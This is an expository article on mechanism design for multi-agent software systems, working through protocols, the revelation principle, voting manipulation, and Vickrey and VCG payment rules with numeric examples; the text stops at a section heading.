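# How public rules of interaction shape the strategies programmers give their agents: mechanism design for multi-agent systems

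## Machines built by different people under shared rules

Mechanism design is a branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that people pursuing their own ends bring about the result the rule-maker wants. An auction is the usual example. The seller cannot see what each bidder would be willing to pay but can set the rules for who wins and what the winner pays, and the bidders adapt their bids to those rules. From 1989 onward, the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin applied the idea to software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. Their agents come from different makers with different aims, so nobody can dictate how all of them behave. Somebody can still set the public rules under which the agents meet, and those rules affect which programs are worth writing.

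An agent's owner is the person or firm whose interests it serves. Its programmer, who may also be the owner, builds, trains or configures it. The rule-maker sets the mechanism (also called the "rules" or "protocol"), which is the public specification of what agents may do and what outcome follows from their actions.

### The standards meeting

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, imagine a meeting where representatives of rival companies agree on how their agents will deal with one another in a particular domain, such as balancing traffic between telecommunications networks or scheduling appointments. They compare several protocols, each with proven properties. One may always reach the best total result but leave a single agent very badly off, while another may narrow the gap between agents but make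 everyone slightly worse off. A protocol may also come with a proof that no company can profit from an agent that cheats, for instance by reporting more network traffic than it has. The representatives weigh these properties and choose a protocol, and each company then writes its own program.

The committee cannot control what a company does internally, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought that any attempt to compel programmers to build their agents in a certain way would probably fail. The committee influences agents indirectly, through rules that determine how much each way of behaving will earn. A programmer who knows the rules picks the program that earns the owner the most, and that program then produces the agent's behavior at run time. A rule-maker who wants honest agents therefore looks for rules under which an honest program earns at least as much as any other. The committee can also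 recommend a strategy, which programmers are free to ignore, and prove that no company would do better with a different one.

All of this depends on separating the rules from the strategy, a distinction Zlotkin and Rosenschein explained with chess. The protocol corresponds to the rules for moving the pieces, and the strategy to the way a player decides on the next move. They also gave the example of parents negotiating over a carpool. The rules might require each parent in turn to propose a driving schedule, which the next parent accepts or answers with another. One parent could open with the schedule that suits their household best and give way a little after each refusal, while another could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each parent chooses their own strategy, but a change in the shared rules can make a good strategy a bad one.

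### One designer or many

Early research on groups of cooperating programs, then called distributed problem solving, assumed that one designer builds the whole system for one overall task. That designer can build any behavior that benefits the system into every agent. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein recalls coining the term "benevolent agents" for the components of such systems, and traces the study of self-interested agents in artificial intelligence to a 1985 paper he wrote with Michael Genesereth. He then worked on mechanism design with Zlotkin, and they collected that work in a 1994 book, *Rules of Encounter*.

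When agents have separate designers, nobody can impose good behavior on all of them at design time. If the computers of two telephone companies negotiate over which will carry a load of messages, each acts for its own company, and appeals to the good of the whole network have no force. The rule-maker can influence them only indirectly, through incentives. Such a system differs from one whose agents share a designer in what the system's designer can decide, but an observer could not always tell the two apart, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein pointed out. A single designer may make agents compete because competition improves the whole system, and rival agents may share information because sharing benefits them.

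### A game with two programs

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for this kind of reasoning, and one small example is enough to explain most of it. In their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) imagine two people who are the only users of the internet. Its traffic protocol, TCP, makes a sender slow down when the network is congested. Each user can install either a correct version of the software, which slows down, or a defective version, which does not. The average delays, in milliseconds, are as follows, with user A's first.

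| | B installs correct | B installs defective |
|---|---|---|
| A installs correct | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| A installs defective | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Utility measures how good an outcome is for an agent, expressed as a number. Here it is the delay with a minus sign, so a wait of 4 ms is worth −4. A strategy is an agent's complete plan for acting under the rules. In this game it is a single choice of software, whereas in chess it would include a reply to every position that could arise. An agent's type is the private information it has that matters to the outcome. The two internet users have no private information, but in a sale the buyer's type might be the most its owner would pay, such as $50.

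A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, no matter what the other agents do. Running the defective software is dominant because it cuts A's wait from 1 ms to 0 if B's version is correct, and from 4 ms to 3 if B's is defective. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. It is an equilibrium for both users to run the defective version, since a user who switched back alone would wait 4 ms instead of 3.

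Equilibrium is a weaker condition than dominance. Two drivers approaching each other on a road without traffic rules are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but neither side is dominant, because the better side depends on the other driver. Zlotkin and Rosenschein saw an advantage for their committee in such cases, because programmers who talk before they build their agents can agree on one equilibrium. A protocol with a good equilibrium may therefore serve them even if it also has bad ones.

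An outcome is Pareto efficient if no agent can gain without another losing. The outcome with two defective versions is not Pareto efficient, since two correct ones would cut both delays from 3 ms to 1 ms. The lopsided outcome, with delays of 0 and 4 ms, is Pareto efficient because any change would hurt the user who now has no delay. "Efficiency" can also mean that the total benefit is as large as possible, and by that standard only the outcome with two correct versions is efficient. The 1996 paper on task oriented domains incorrectly states that neither sense implies the other. A companion paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, correctly states that an outcome with the largest total is always Pareto efficient, though a Pareto efficient outcome need not have the largest total. If one agent could still gain without another losing,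 the total could be larger.

So two sensible users end up with a result that both dislike. According to Shoham and Leyton-Brown, letting them talk beforehand would not change this if they play only once. Changing the rules would change it. Suppose that the routers could recognize a connection that fails to back off, and delayed its packets by a further 2 ms. Against a correct opponent, the defective version would then bring a delay of 2 ms and the correct version 1 ms. Against a defective opponent, the delays would be 5 ms and 4 ms. The correct version would therefore be dominant, as it would be with any penalty above 1 ms, without any change to either user's computer. If both users ran the correct version, neither would be penalized. The example depends heavily on the assumption that the routers can tell one version from the other.

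### Laws that presume obedience

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposed another way to coordinate agents with many programmers, this time without incentives. Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind Gofer, a project that aimed to fill a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. Putting one programmer in charge of all the robots was unrealistic, partly because every new robot would mean reprogramming the others. But if all the programmers did as they liked, the robots would get in one another's way so often that they would either swamp a central traffic controller or have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested a middle way, the social law, a restriction that all programmers accept in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the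 path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

A law can be too strict as well as too loose. On a square grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, one law that Shoham and Tennenholtz examined requires every robot to keep moving along a single winding circuit through all the points. No robots collide, but a robot may have to travel around the entire grid, on the order of *n*² steps, to reach a nearby point. Their second law adds a coarser grid of one-way streets and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first. If robots can detect others one step away, this law prevents collisions and still lets each programmer plan routes close to the shortest. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a good law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, but the rule-maker has to solve the problem only once, before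 the robots start to move.

These guarantees hold only if everyone obeys. At the end of their paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz listed "law-abiding citizenship" among their harder assumptions and asked how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. For some laws the assumption is safe. A robot that drives on the left among robots that keep right will mostly crash, so its programmer has good reason to comply. The assumption is less safe for a law requiring internet users to install the correct software, since each user does better by breaking it while the others obey. Zlotkin and Rosenschein raised this objection to social laws, and for this reason they insisted on rules that each programmer would follow out of self-interest.

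Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, acknowledged that some laws may be irrational to obey when each agent has a different designer, and defined a stable social law as one that makes deviation irrational as long as the other agent complies. The agents judge each strategy by its worst possible result. A convention prescribes one exact action to each agent, while a law may allow several. Tennenholtz proved that some encounters have a stable law but no stable convention, and that others have no stable law at all.

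The internet game is an encounter of the latter sort if the law has to guarantee each user a delay of 1 ms or less. Only banning both users from running defective software guarantees this, and either user can then cut their own delay to zero by ignoring the ban. The rule-maker therefore has to change the consequences of the actions, as the routers' penalty did, because no restriction on the existing actions will solve the problem.

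### What a good standard should have

Zlotkin and Rosenschein offered five criteria that the company representatives can use to compare protocols. A protocol is efficient if its agreements waste nothing the agents could have had. They put Pareto efficiency ahead of the largest total because, they argued, a self-interested agent would not generally accept less for itself just to raise the total. A protocol is stable if no programmer has reason to replace the recommended strategy with another, and simple if it requires little computation and few messages. It is distributed if it has no central decision-maker, whose overload or breakdown would hold up all the agents. It is symmetric if it does not treat agents differently for irrelevant reasons, such as which company made them, though it may still treat an agent differently because that agent has more work to do.

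Stability matters more than its place in the list suggests. Suppose the committee recommends a strategy that is efficient when everyone uses it, but that some other program can exploit. Sooner or later a company will write that program, its rivals will spend money on guessing what it does, and the protocol will lose the efficiency it was chosen for. Under a stable protocol, companies avoid this expense because they have nothing to gain from outguessing each other. Stability matters most in open systems, where new agents keep arriving with goals and strategies that no committee foresaw.

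Zlotkin and Rosenschein warned that the five sometimes conflict, efficiency and stability in particular. They left it to the designers agreeing on the rules to decide how much each should count. They also did not expect one protocol to suit every kind of work, since a protocol that gives no reward for lying in one setting may reward it in one that looks much the same.

### Why machines seemed the better players

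Economists developed game theory to explain people, but it describes them rather badly. The theory assumes that each player chooses a complete strategy before the game and then follows it without change, and hardly anyone plans for every possibility. Zlotkin and Rosenschein observed that for computers this assumption was "a simple description of the current reality", because someone writes the program and then it runs. They added that machines can be consistent and narrow in purpose, with a measure of utility written explicitly into the code. They did not claim that the fit was perfect, because game theory often assumes unlimited reasoning power, which computers also lack.

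The economist Hal Varian reached a similar view in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (1995). He agreed with critics that game theory's picture of human behavior is "hyper-rational", and suggested that this might make it an appropriate model for software. But he also saw dangers peculiar to programs. To bargain well, a buying agent has to know the most its owner would pay, and a seller who learned that figure could charge exactly that much. A fixed strategy can also reveal an owner's limit. If a selling agent accepts any offer above its owner's lowest price, a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in small steps until the agent accepts, paying barely more than the minimum. The same predictability that helps people analyze a program lets others exploit it, unless the rules remove the advantage of knowing what it will do.

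The question was still open twenty years later. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning* (2015) reports that Parkes and the computer scientist Michael Wellman were asking whether neoclassical economics would predict the behavior of AI systems better than it predicts people's, and whether researchers were beginning to understand how to design the rules for interactions between such systems.

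The programmer's part has changed since then. *AI Mediators* (2025), a position paper, lists the choices that now go into an AI agent, including the prompt, the tools, the underlying model and the fine-tuning method, and notes that an agent's success often depends on the choices behind its competitors. Rivals at a standards meeting face a similar situation. But choosing a prompt is different from writing a strategy, because a programmer who has made all these choices may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a given encounter.

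## How a mechanism is defined and when honesty can be built into it

Mechanism design deals with choosing a good outcome when the agents know things that the rule-maker does not and may have reasons to hide them. This is usually the case, and a rule-maker who knew every agent's type could just order the best outcome. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, illustrates the problem with an energy authority that must choose a single fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares mostly about convenience and Bob about safety. Their rankings also depend on how much weight they give the future, which is little in state 1 and a great deal in state 2. Both consumers know which state they are in, but the authority does not.

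| | Ranking in state 1 | Ranking in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it asks each of them to name the state. It chooses oil if both answer 1, chooses gas if both answer 2, and tosses a coin between the two if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always answers 1. The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and chooses the right fuel half the time.

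Maskin's solution is to change the outcome when the answers differ. If Alice answers 1 and Bob 2, the authority chooses coal, and if Alice answers 2 and Bob 1, it chooses nuclear power. In state 1, honest answers bring oil. If Alice alone lied, she would get nuclear power, her last choice, and if Bob alone lied, he would get coal, which he likes less than oil. In state 2, honest answers bring gas. If Alice alone lied, she would get coal, and if Bob alone lied, he would get nuclear power, and each likes that result less than gas. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium in both states, and it is the only one.

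### The parts of a mechanism

Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives a general definition with the same parts. There are *n* agents, and agent *i* has a type *t*ᵢ, which determines the utility *u*ᵢ(*o*, *t*ᵢ) it gets from an outcome *o*. The rule-maker's aim is expressed as a social choice function *f*, which assigns a desired outcome *f*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) to every combination of types. In the energy example, *f* assigns oil to state 1 and gas to state 2.

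A mechanism consists of a set of possible actions for each agent and an outcome function *g*, which maps the agents' actions to an outcome. An action can be a bid, a ballot or a series of offers, and the outcome includes any payments. The rule-maker chooses the action sets and *g*. A strategy *s*ᵢ specifies an action *s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) for each type *t*ᵢ that agent *i* might have. A software agent's strategy is its program, which takes the type as input and returns the action as output.

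The mechanism implements *f* if it has an equilibrium that produces the wanted outcome for every combination of types:

*g*(*s*₁(*t*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*t*ₙ)) = *f*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

If every *s*ᵢ is a dominant strategy, the mechanism implements *f* in dominant strategies, and a programmer does not need to know anything about the other agents. A Bayesian equilibrium is less demanding, because each agent's strategy only has to be the best on average, given its beliefs about how likely the others' types are and provided that the others keep to their strategies.

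The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) illustrates this with a double auction, in which a seller and a buyer name prices for an object at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the object is worth between $0 and $100 to each of them, all values are equally likely, and each knows only their own value. In one equilibrium, a seller with value *w* asks for 2*w*/3 + 25 dollars, and a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 8⅓ dollars. (Sellers above $75 and buyers below $25 name their true values and never trade.) A seller with a value of $30 asks for $45, a buyer with a value of $70 bids $55, and they trade at $50. But a buyer with a value of $40 bids only $35, so they don't trade, although the object is worth $10 more to the buyer. In this equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least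 $25 higher than the seller's.

### Telling the truth and taking part

In a direct mechanism, an agent's only action is to report a type, which may be false. The outcome function then has the same inputs as *f*, and the rule-maker can apply *f* to the reports. The mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible, in dominant strategies if

*u*ᵢ(*f*(*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ), *t*ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*f*(*t*ᵢ′, *t*₋ᵢ), *t*ᵢ)

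*t*ᵢ is agent *i*'s true type, *t*ᵢ′ is any other type it could report, and *t*₋ᵢ is the other agents' reports. The left side is the agent's utility if it is honest, and the right side is its utility if it lies. The true type *t*ᵢ appears at the end of both sides because a lie can change the outcome but not how much the agent values it. The inequality must hold for every agent, true type, lie and combination of reports from the others. In the Bayesian version, it only has to hold on average over the others' types, assuming they report honestly.

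A mechanism that requires agents to report their types is not necessarily truthful. If the double auction required both sides to report what the object is worth to them and used their reports as the two prices, the seller would still gain by overstating and the buyer by understating.

Agents that are free to stay away also have to expect some benefit from taking part. If staying out has a utility of zero, the participation condition is

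*u*ᵢ(*f*(*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ), *t*ᵢ) ≥ 0

for every combination of types or, in a weaker version, on average once the agent knows its own type. This condition can rule out projects that would benefit everyone. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if a public project needs unanimous, voluntary support, the chance of funding it falls toward zero as the group grows. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sees a possible historical example in the drainage of marshland, which English villages agreed on much earlier than French ones, arguably because the French villages required unanimity.

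Leonid Hurwicz defined mechanisms as systems of messages in 1960 and introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. He proved that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy while keeping participation voluntary and outcomes Pareto efficient. He shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who developed much of the theory that followed.

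### The revelation principle

The revelation principle states that if any mechanism implements *f*, then a truthful direct mechanism implements *f* too. A rule-maker therefore does not have to examine the endless variety of possible auctions, votes and bargaining procedures. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and Myerson later stated it in its most general form.

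The proof starts with a mechanism whose outcome function *g* and equilibrium strategies *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ implement *f*, and builds a truthful mechanism from it. In the new mechanism, every agent reports a type. The mechanism works out the action *s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) that each agent *i*'s strategy would have chosen for that type, then applies *g* to these actions. If everyone is honest, the outcome is *f*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), as before.

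Suppose agent *i* has type *t*ᵢ but reports *t*ᵢ′. The new mechanism then uses the action *s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ′). The agent could have taken that action under the original rules, but it would have done no better than with *s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), because *s*ᵢ was an equilibrium strategy. So the agent gains nothing by lying under the new rules either. If *s*ᵢ was dominant, this is true whatever the others report. If the equilibrium was Bayesian, it is true on average, as long as the others are honest.

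In the double auction, the seller would now report $30 and the buyer $70. The mechanism would calculate the prices of $45 and $55 for them, which Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) describe with the phrase "the mechanism lies for them." The two would then trade at $50, as before.

This simplifies the programmer's task, because the program only has to find out what its owner wants and report it, without modeling its competitors. But the owner gets no better result. The seller with a value of $30 and the buyer with a value of $40 still do not trade, because the truthful version reproduces the old equilibrium, including its missed trades. The strategy built into the double auction also depends on the belief that all values are equally likely. If that belief is wrong, the mechanism may calculate the wrong prices, and a programmer who knows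 this may gain by lying.

The principle also helps prove that some goals are impossible. If no truthful direct mechanism achieves a goal, no mechanism does. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used this argument in 1983 to show that if a buyer and a seller take part voluntarily and receive no outside subsidy, no rules can make them trade whenever the buyer values the object more. With the values assumed above, the equilibrium with the $25 gap achieves the largest possible average gain.

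The proof leaves out several things that matter to people who build agents, including privacy. Brown University describes an ascending auction that stops when only one bidder still wants the item, so the winner never has to reveal the most they would have paid. In a direct mechanism, the winner's agent has to report that figure, which Varian feared a seller might learn. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also expected that owners would sometimes want their agents to keep secrets. The principle also does not guarantee that the truthful version is "simple, fast or computable" (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026).

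*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) points out that honest reports also do not let the rule-maker observe what agents do afterwards. In the internet game, the routers would still have to detect the defective software. If agents do not know how types are distributed but can see how often others send each message, replacing the original messages with reports of types may change what the agents learn. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) shows that a simple application of the principle fails in this case.

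### Why voting rules reward lies

Often, no acceptable rule makes honesty a dominant strategy. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved this in the 1970s for rules that pick one winner from the agents' rankings. If at least three options can win and an agent may have any ranking, the only such rules that make honesty a dominant strategy are dictatorships, in which one particular agent's favorite always wins. With only two options, a majority vote makes honesty a dominant strategy without a dictator.

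Nisan derives this result from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow showed that if such a rule respects unanimous rankings and orders each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, it must copy the ranking of one person, called a dictator. Nisan uses a truthful voting rule to build a group ranking. To compare two options, he moves both to the top of everyone's ranking and checks which one wins. Because the voting rule is truthful, the group ranking meets Arrow's conditions, so there must be a dictator.

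A program can gain by lying. Suppose five scheduling programs vote on a day for a meeting, and ties go to the earlier day.

| Program | True ranking |
|---|---|
| A | Monday, Wednesday, Tuesday |
| B and C | Wednesday, Monday, Tuesday |
| D | Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday |
| E | Tuesday, Monday, Wednesday |

Under plurality rule, each program votes for one day. If all are honest, Tuesday and Wednesday get two votes each and Monday gets one, so Tuesday wins the tie. Tuesday is A's last choice. By voting for Wednesday instead of Monday, A makes Wednesday win by three votes to two.

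The committee might switch to the Borda count, which gives two points to a program's first choice and one to its second. Honest rankings give Wednesday 6 points, Monday 5 and Tuesday 4. But if A moves Wednesday from second place to last, all three days have 5 points, and Monday, A's favorite, wins the tie. Although the Borda count removes the incentive for the earlier lie, it gives A a reason to misreport its ranking.

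A program that knows the other ballots can find such a lie by brute force, since three options allow only six rankings. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, use exhaustive search to identify every profitable ballot in their test elections. The task is harder with less information, and the theorem does not establish how often a profitable lie exists or how easy it is to find. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, investigated this by training neural networks to misreport. According to Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, the networks could manipulate the Borda count relatively easily but had more trouble with instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes.

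Lying can also backfire. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (2017) gives an example in which either of two voters would gain by lying alone, but if both lie, the option they like least wins. Each voter's programmer would have to guess what the other programmer would do, and a stable protocol is supposed to make such guessing unnecessary.

The theorem does not apply if the rule-maker can relax one of its conditions. One way is to use payments, which let a mechanism take account of how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. It may also help if some rankings cannot occur. Suppose every agent has an ideal day and likes other days less the further they are from it in either direction. The rule-maker can then ask for the ideal days and choose the median. An agent whose ideal day is later than the median can change the result only by naming a day before the median, which makes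 the result worse for it. In the example above, this restriction would exclude the rankings of A, B and C, who put the middle day last. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* identifies restricted preferences as the relevant way to avoid the theorem for AI agents.

A third possibility is to settle for Bayesian equilibrium, where honesty only has to be the best strategy on average. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found such a mechanism for public projects that is fully Pareto efficient. But some people who know their own type would prefer not to take part, so it works only if participation is compulsory.

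### Is one good equilibrium enough?

Nisan's definition of implementation allows a mechanism to have bad equilibria alongside the good one. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, calls this partial implementation and contrasts it with stricter versions in which every equilibrium must produce a wanted outcome. Economists who use the stricter versions worry that agents may end up in a bad equilibrium. Zlotkin and Rosenschein required only one good equilibrium, since the companies in their setting can agree on it beforehand. They expected this weaker requirement to make some goals achievable that the stricter one rules out.

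A variation on Maskin's energy example can test this. State 1 is as before. In state 2, Bob's ranking is unchanged, and Alice's changes only at the bottom, where nuclear power moves ahead of coal. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Maskin proved that no mechanism can achieve this in all its equilibria. Any equilibrium strategies that produce oil in state 1 are still an equilibrium in state 2, where they produce oil instead of nuclear power. Bob has no new reason to deviate, and gas is still the only fuel Alice prefers to oil, so any deviation that helped her in state 2 would also have helped her in state 1.

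The authority can still easily arrange one good equilibrium by choosing oil if both answer 1, nuclear power if both answer 2, and coal if they disagree. If only one consumer lies, the result is always coal, which in each state both consumers like less than the fuel they would get by being honest. Zlotkin and Rosenschein were therefore right that, under this rule, if two companies agreed to install honest programs for Alice and Bob, neither would gain by secretly installing a different one.

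But that agreement may be hard to reach. State 2 has a second equilibrium, in which both answer 1 and get oil. Alice prefers this to nuclear power and Bob does not, so their companies would have to resolve a conflict of interest before they could agree on a strategy. If each installed the program that suited its own client, the answers would differ and both clients would get coal.

A meeting helps more when the same equilibrium is bad for everyone. The double auction has infinitely many equilibria, with total gains ranging from the maximum possible down to zero. In one of the worst, the seller always asks for $100 and the buyer always bids nothing, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Two companies that talked first would easily avoid this outcome. A newcomer who missed the meeting could look up the agreed strategy and would have good reason to adopt it if the others were using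 it.

The argument is weakest when the agents and the rule-maker want different things. At the standards meeting, the companies choose rules for their own benefit, but a seller who designs an auction has interests opposed to the bidders'. Robert Wilson showed in 1979 that some auctions of divisible goods have equilibria in which the bidders share the goods at a very low price. Bidders' programmers who could choose an equilibrium together would have good reason to choose one of these. The economist Paul Klemperer, cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, says that implicit collusion of this kind has plagued the British electricity market.

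Such a rule-maker has good reason to judge a mechanism by its worst equilibrium, and stricter implementation is sometimes possible. Maskin showed that stricter implementation requires monotonicity. This means that an outcome wanted in one state must still be wanted in another if it does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking. The second energy example violates this, because oil does not fall in either ranking but stops being wanted. With three or more agents, monotonicity is sufficient if the rule-maker also accepts any outcome that all agents but one rank first. In 1991, Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava modified the double auction so that every equilibrium achieves the best result the agents' incentives allow.

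## Payment rules that make honest bidding the best program

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use only rankings. If agents can also pay and receive money, a rule-maker can make honesty a dominant strategy for a wide range of decisions. Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrated this with a telephone call. When a customer dials a long-distance number, a chip in the telephone takes a split second to collect per-minute prices from the carriers' computers and place the call with the lowest bidder. MCI can carry the call for 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23. These costs include an acceptable profit, and each company knows only its own cost.

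### When the winner receives its own bid

Suppose the winning carrier receives the price it bid. If MCI's program bids 18 cents, it wins but earns nothing beyond its minimum. It would earn more by bidding higher while staying below AT&T's bid, but it does not know that bid. If it guesses that no rival will go below 22 cents and bids 21, it loses to an AT&T bid of 20, and the call goes to a carrier with higher costs. Each company therefore has reason to pay programmers to model its rivals, including which of their switching stations are out of service. By the criteria of the standards meeting, the protocol is distributed and symmetric, but it is not stable, simple or efficient.

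How far the bids rise depends on what the carriers believe about each other. Suppose there are *n* carriers, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. In equilibrium, a carrier with cost *c* bids

*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

Brown University's *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) has a proof for buyers, who bid below their values, and the same steps work for carriers. Assume that all the rivals use the formula, and let one carrier bid *z*. A rival bids more than *z* if its cost is above (*nz* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which has a probability of *n*(1 − *z*)/(*n* − 1). The carrier wins only if all *n* − 1 rivals bid more, so its expected profit is

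(*z* − *c*) × [*n*(1 − *z*)/(*n* − 1)]ⁿ⁻¹

A higher *z* brings more profit per call but a smaller chance of winning. The derivative is zero when 1 − *z* = (*n* − 1)(*z* − *c*), and solving for *z* gives the formula.

If the highest possible cost is 30 cents, each of three carriers bids its cost plus a third of the difference between that cost and 30. MCI bids 22 cents, AT&T 23.3 and Sprint 25.3. With ten carriers, MCI would add only 1.2 cents to its cost. The carrier with the lowest cost still wins because all of them use the same formula, but this requires them to have the same beliefs. If MCI's programmer thought costs could go as high as 40 cents, MCI would bid 25.3 and lose to AT&T.

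### When the winner receives the second-lowest bid

Under a different payment rule, the telephone still chooses the lowest bidder but pays it the second-lowest bid. The economist William Vickrey proposed this kind of auction in 1961. Ausubel and Milgrom write in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that his discovery was largely ignored for a decade.

Honest bidding is now a dominant strategy. A carrier with cost *c* whose lowest-bidding rival bids *m* is paid *m* if it wins, for a profit of *m* − *c*, and earns nothing if it loses.

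- If *m* is above *c*, an honest bid wins and earns *m* − *c*. Any other bid below *m* earns exactly the same, and a bid above *m* loses the call.
- If *m* is below *c*, an honest bid loses and earns nothing. Any other bid above *m* also loses, while a bid below *m* wins a call that costs more than it brings in.
- If *m* equals *c*, the carrier earns nothing whether it wins or loses.

For example, AT&T could take the call from MCI by bidding 17 cents, but it would receive 18 cents for a call that costs it 20. The rule works because a carrier's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives for winning. A programmer who understands the proof can stop modeling the other companies and write a program that works out its own cost and bids it. (A program that learns to bid by trial and error may still take a while to get there.)

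With honest bids, MCI wins and the caller pays 20 cents instead of 18. Zlotkin and Rosenschein called this premium the cost of the protocol's good properties and expected it to be small with many carriers. But with the beliefs assumed above, MCI would have bid 22 cents under the old rule, so comparing the new price with 18 cents is too harsh on the new rule.

On average, the two rules cost the caller the same. With costs between 0 and 1, the expected price is 2/(*n* + 1) under either rule, or 15 cents for three carriers and a maximum of 30. This is an instance of the revenue equivalence theorem, which Nisan proves for bidders who care only about their average gain. If two mechanisms lead to the same decisions in equilibrium, and each agent has at least one type for which it expects to pay the same under both, then each agent expects to pay the same under both for every type. The equivalence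 fails when bidders dislike risk, because they bid more cautiously when the winner is paid its own price, which favors whoever runs the auction.

A rule-maker who wants more money therefore has to change who wins. In Nisan's example, a second-price auction with two bidders, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, brings in 1/3 on average. A minimum price of 1/2 raises this to 5/12 and keeps honest bidding a dominant strategy, but a quarter of the time neither bidder reaches the minimum and the item goes unsold.

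The carriers also have to trust the telephone's software. If it inserted a fake bid of 18.5 cents, the caller would save 1.5 cents a minute at MCI's expense. In *Shill-Proof Auctions*, Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) study the equivalent trick by sellers, who can pose as bidders to push up the price. They prove that a Dutch auction with a suitable minimum price is the only revenue-maximizing format that gives a seller no reason to do this even if the seller knows every bidder's value. But the price in a Dutch auction falls until someone accepts it, so bidders again have to guess about their rivals to decide how long to wait.

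### The general rule

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended Vickrey's idea far beyond auctions. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each agent *i* reports a value *v*ᵢ(*a*), in money, for every possible outcome *a*. The mechanism chooses the outcome *a*\* with the largest total reported value. In the most common version, agent *i* then pays

*p*ᵢ = maxₐ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*a*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*a*\*)

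The first term is the most the other agents could have had if agent *i* had not counted, and the second is what they actually get. Agent *i* therefore pays for the harm its presence does to them.

Subtracting this payment from the agent's own value gives its utility:

[*v*ᵢ(*a*\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*a*\*)] − maxₐ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*a*)

The part in brackets is the total value to everyone, and agent *i*'s report has no effect on the last term. So the best outcome for the agent is the one that maximizes this total, counted with its true value. If the agent is honest, the mechanism chooses that outcome, whatever the others report. The argument requires the mechanism to find the true maximum, which may be impractical when there are many outcomes.

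The telephone auction is a special case in which values are negative because carrying a call costs money. Without MCI, AT&T would have carried the call at a cost of 20 cents. Because MCI carries it instead, the other carriers bear no cost. The formula gives a payment of −20 cents, so MCI receives 20 cents.

Suppose three companies share a network, and their agents must decide whether to move its maintenance from night to afternoon. The move is worth $30 to A but costs B $10 and C $15. The total is +$5, so they make the move.

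| Agent | Value of the move | Total for the other two | Decision without this agent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$30 | −$25 | no move | $25 |
| B | −$10 | +$15 | move | $0 |
| C | −$15 | +$20 | move | $0 |

A pays $25 and keeps a gain of $5. It would pay the same if it had claimed a value of $100. To avoid paying, it would have to report less than $25, which would stop the move. C could also stop the move by claiming a loss of $21, but it would then have to pay $20 for changing the decision, to avoid a loss of $15.

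B and C are worse off than before and receive nothing. Nisan shows that this version of VCG satisfies the participation condition if no outcome has a negative value for any agent, but here at least one does. B and C would take part only if they were obliged to or expected to gain overall from many such decisions.

### The Clarke tax among programs

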